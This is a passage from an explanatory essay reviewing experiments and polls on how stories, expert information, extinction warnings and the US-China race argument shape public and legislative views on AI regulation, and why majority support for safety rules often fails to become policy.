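*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested messages on serving officials. In late 2021, the researchers sent more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the organisation sending it, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted the offices that clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one.

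Stories increased this engagement by 34 per cent compared with the background emails, and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The competition and ethics emails worked equally well, so a story about China had no particular advantage with legislators, at least in 2021.

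But a click shows only that someone paid attention, not that they agreed, and that person may have been an aide. The experiment also compared competition with present harms, so it can't show how legislators would respond to a warning of catastrophe. None of these studies of officials covers members of Congress, the president's advisers or foreign governments, and all the officials answered before the AI break-ins of 2026.

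### What an experiment on warnings can establish

Critics of the extinction warnings say that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online studies between February and June 2024. The studies worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four groups.
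2. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI catastrophes, another's about present harms such as bias, and the third's about benefits. The fourth group read nothing.
3. Everyone then rated AI's potential to cause catastrophes, present harms and benefits.
4. The researchers compared the groups' average ratings.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their ratings must come from the headlines or chance. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep differences in writing from affecting the results.

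In the first study, of 3,000 Americans, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third study, of 4,800 Americans, the rise was 0.25 points. Both effects are small, each equivalent to about one in four readers moving up by one point.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, people who read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third study did not find this effect. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The 0.42-point difference narrowly missed significance after this correction (p = 0.051).

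The experiment shows that reading a few headlines can make people take catastrophic risk slightly more seriously. People gave their ratings in the same session, so it does not show that the effect lasts. They also read only one side of the argument, while voters who hear a warning usually hear the reply about China too. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is different from supporting a law. The second study included questions about support for AI policies, but the main article does not report the answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that warnings might still redirect funding or regulators' attention even if they don't distract individuals.

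*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in seven countries, including the United States and China, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation. That is only a correlation, and people may call AI risky because they already want rules for it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) provide stronger evidence that a message can change policy views in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. In their randomised experiment on 2,142 Americans, good news about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulating it.

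Extinction may still be a poor subject for persuasion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Many people already accept the general warning. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The White House also responded more readily to Mythos, a specific threat to computer systems, than to three years of general warnings.

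### Testing the race argument

There is less evidence on how the race argument affects opinion. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a randomised test in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. One group then read an article urging investment to stay ahead of China. Two other groups read articles saying that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these articles quoted Elon Musk, and the other included an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

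The call to stay ahead had little effect. The Musk article reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27 per cent, but the Hawking article, which gave much the same warning, made little difference. Because the result depended on who gave the warning, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The experiment also can't show what happens when a politician brings up China, because even the control group had read about the arms race. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for AI developers.

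A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closer to that question but has a weaker design. It asked people whether they preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible or to limit it, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still wanted limits. The race argument may account for that rise, but the poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer because the second question hinted at what the pollster expected.

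In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the sample about China's progress and then ask everyone about the same safety law, such as compulsory testing before release. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

### Why majorities don't become law

Poll respondents give up nothing by choosing safety. Someone who accepts slower AI development doesn't know how much slower it would be, and may change his mind if his employer or pension fund loses money. The race argument would also be much more persuasive during a real crisis with China than in a questionnaire.

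Policy can also go against a clear majority. The AI Policy Institute ran its June 2026 poll eight days after Trump signed an order that made government review of frontier models voluntary. Voters preferred compulsory review by 65 per cent to 22 per cent. Only 16 per cent of voters, and 20 per cent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which the White House had been trying to do since 2025.

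One reason is that few people vote on AI alone. Politicians can safely ignore 80 per cent of the public if hardly any of those people would switch parties over the issue. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres in a Marquette poll before the midterms, but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, Free Press Journal reports. A company facing a new rule, by contrast, may care about little else and can pay lobbyists to fight it.
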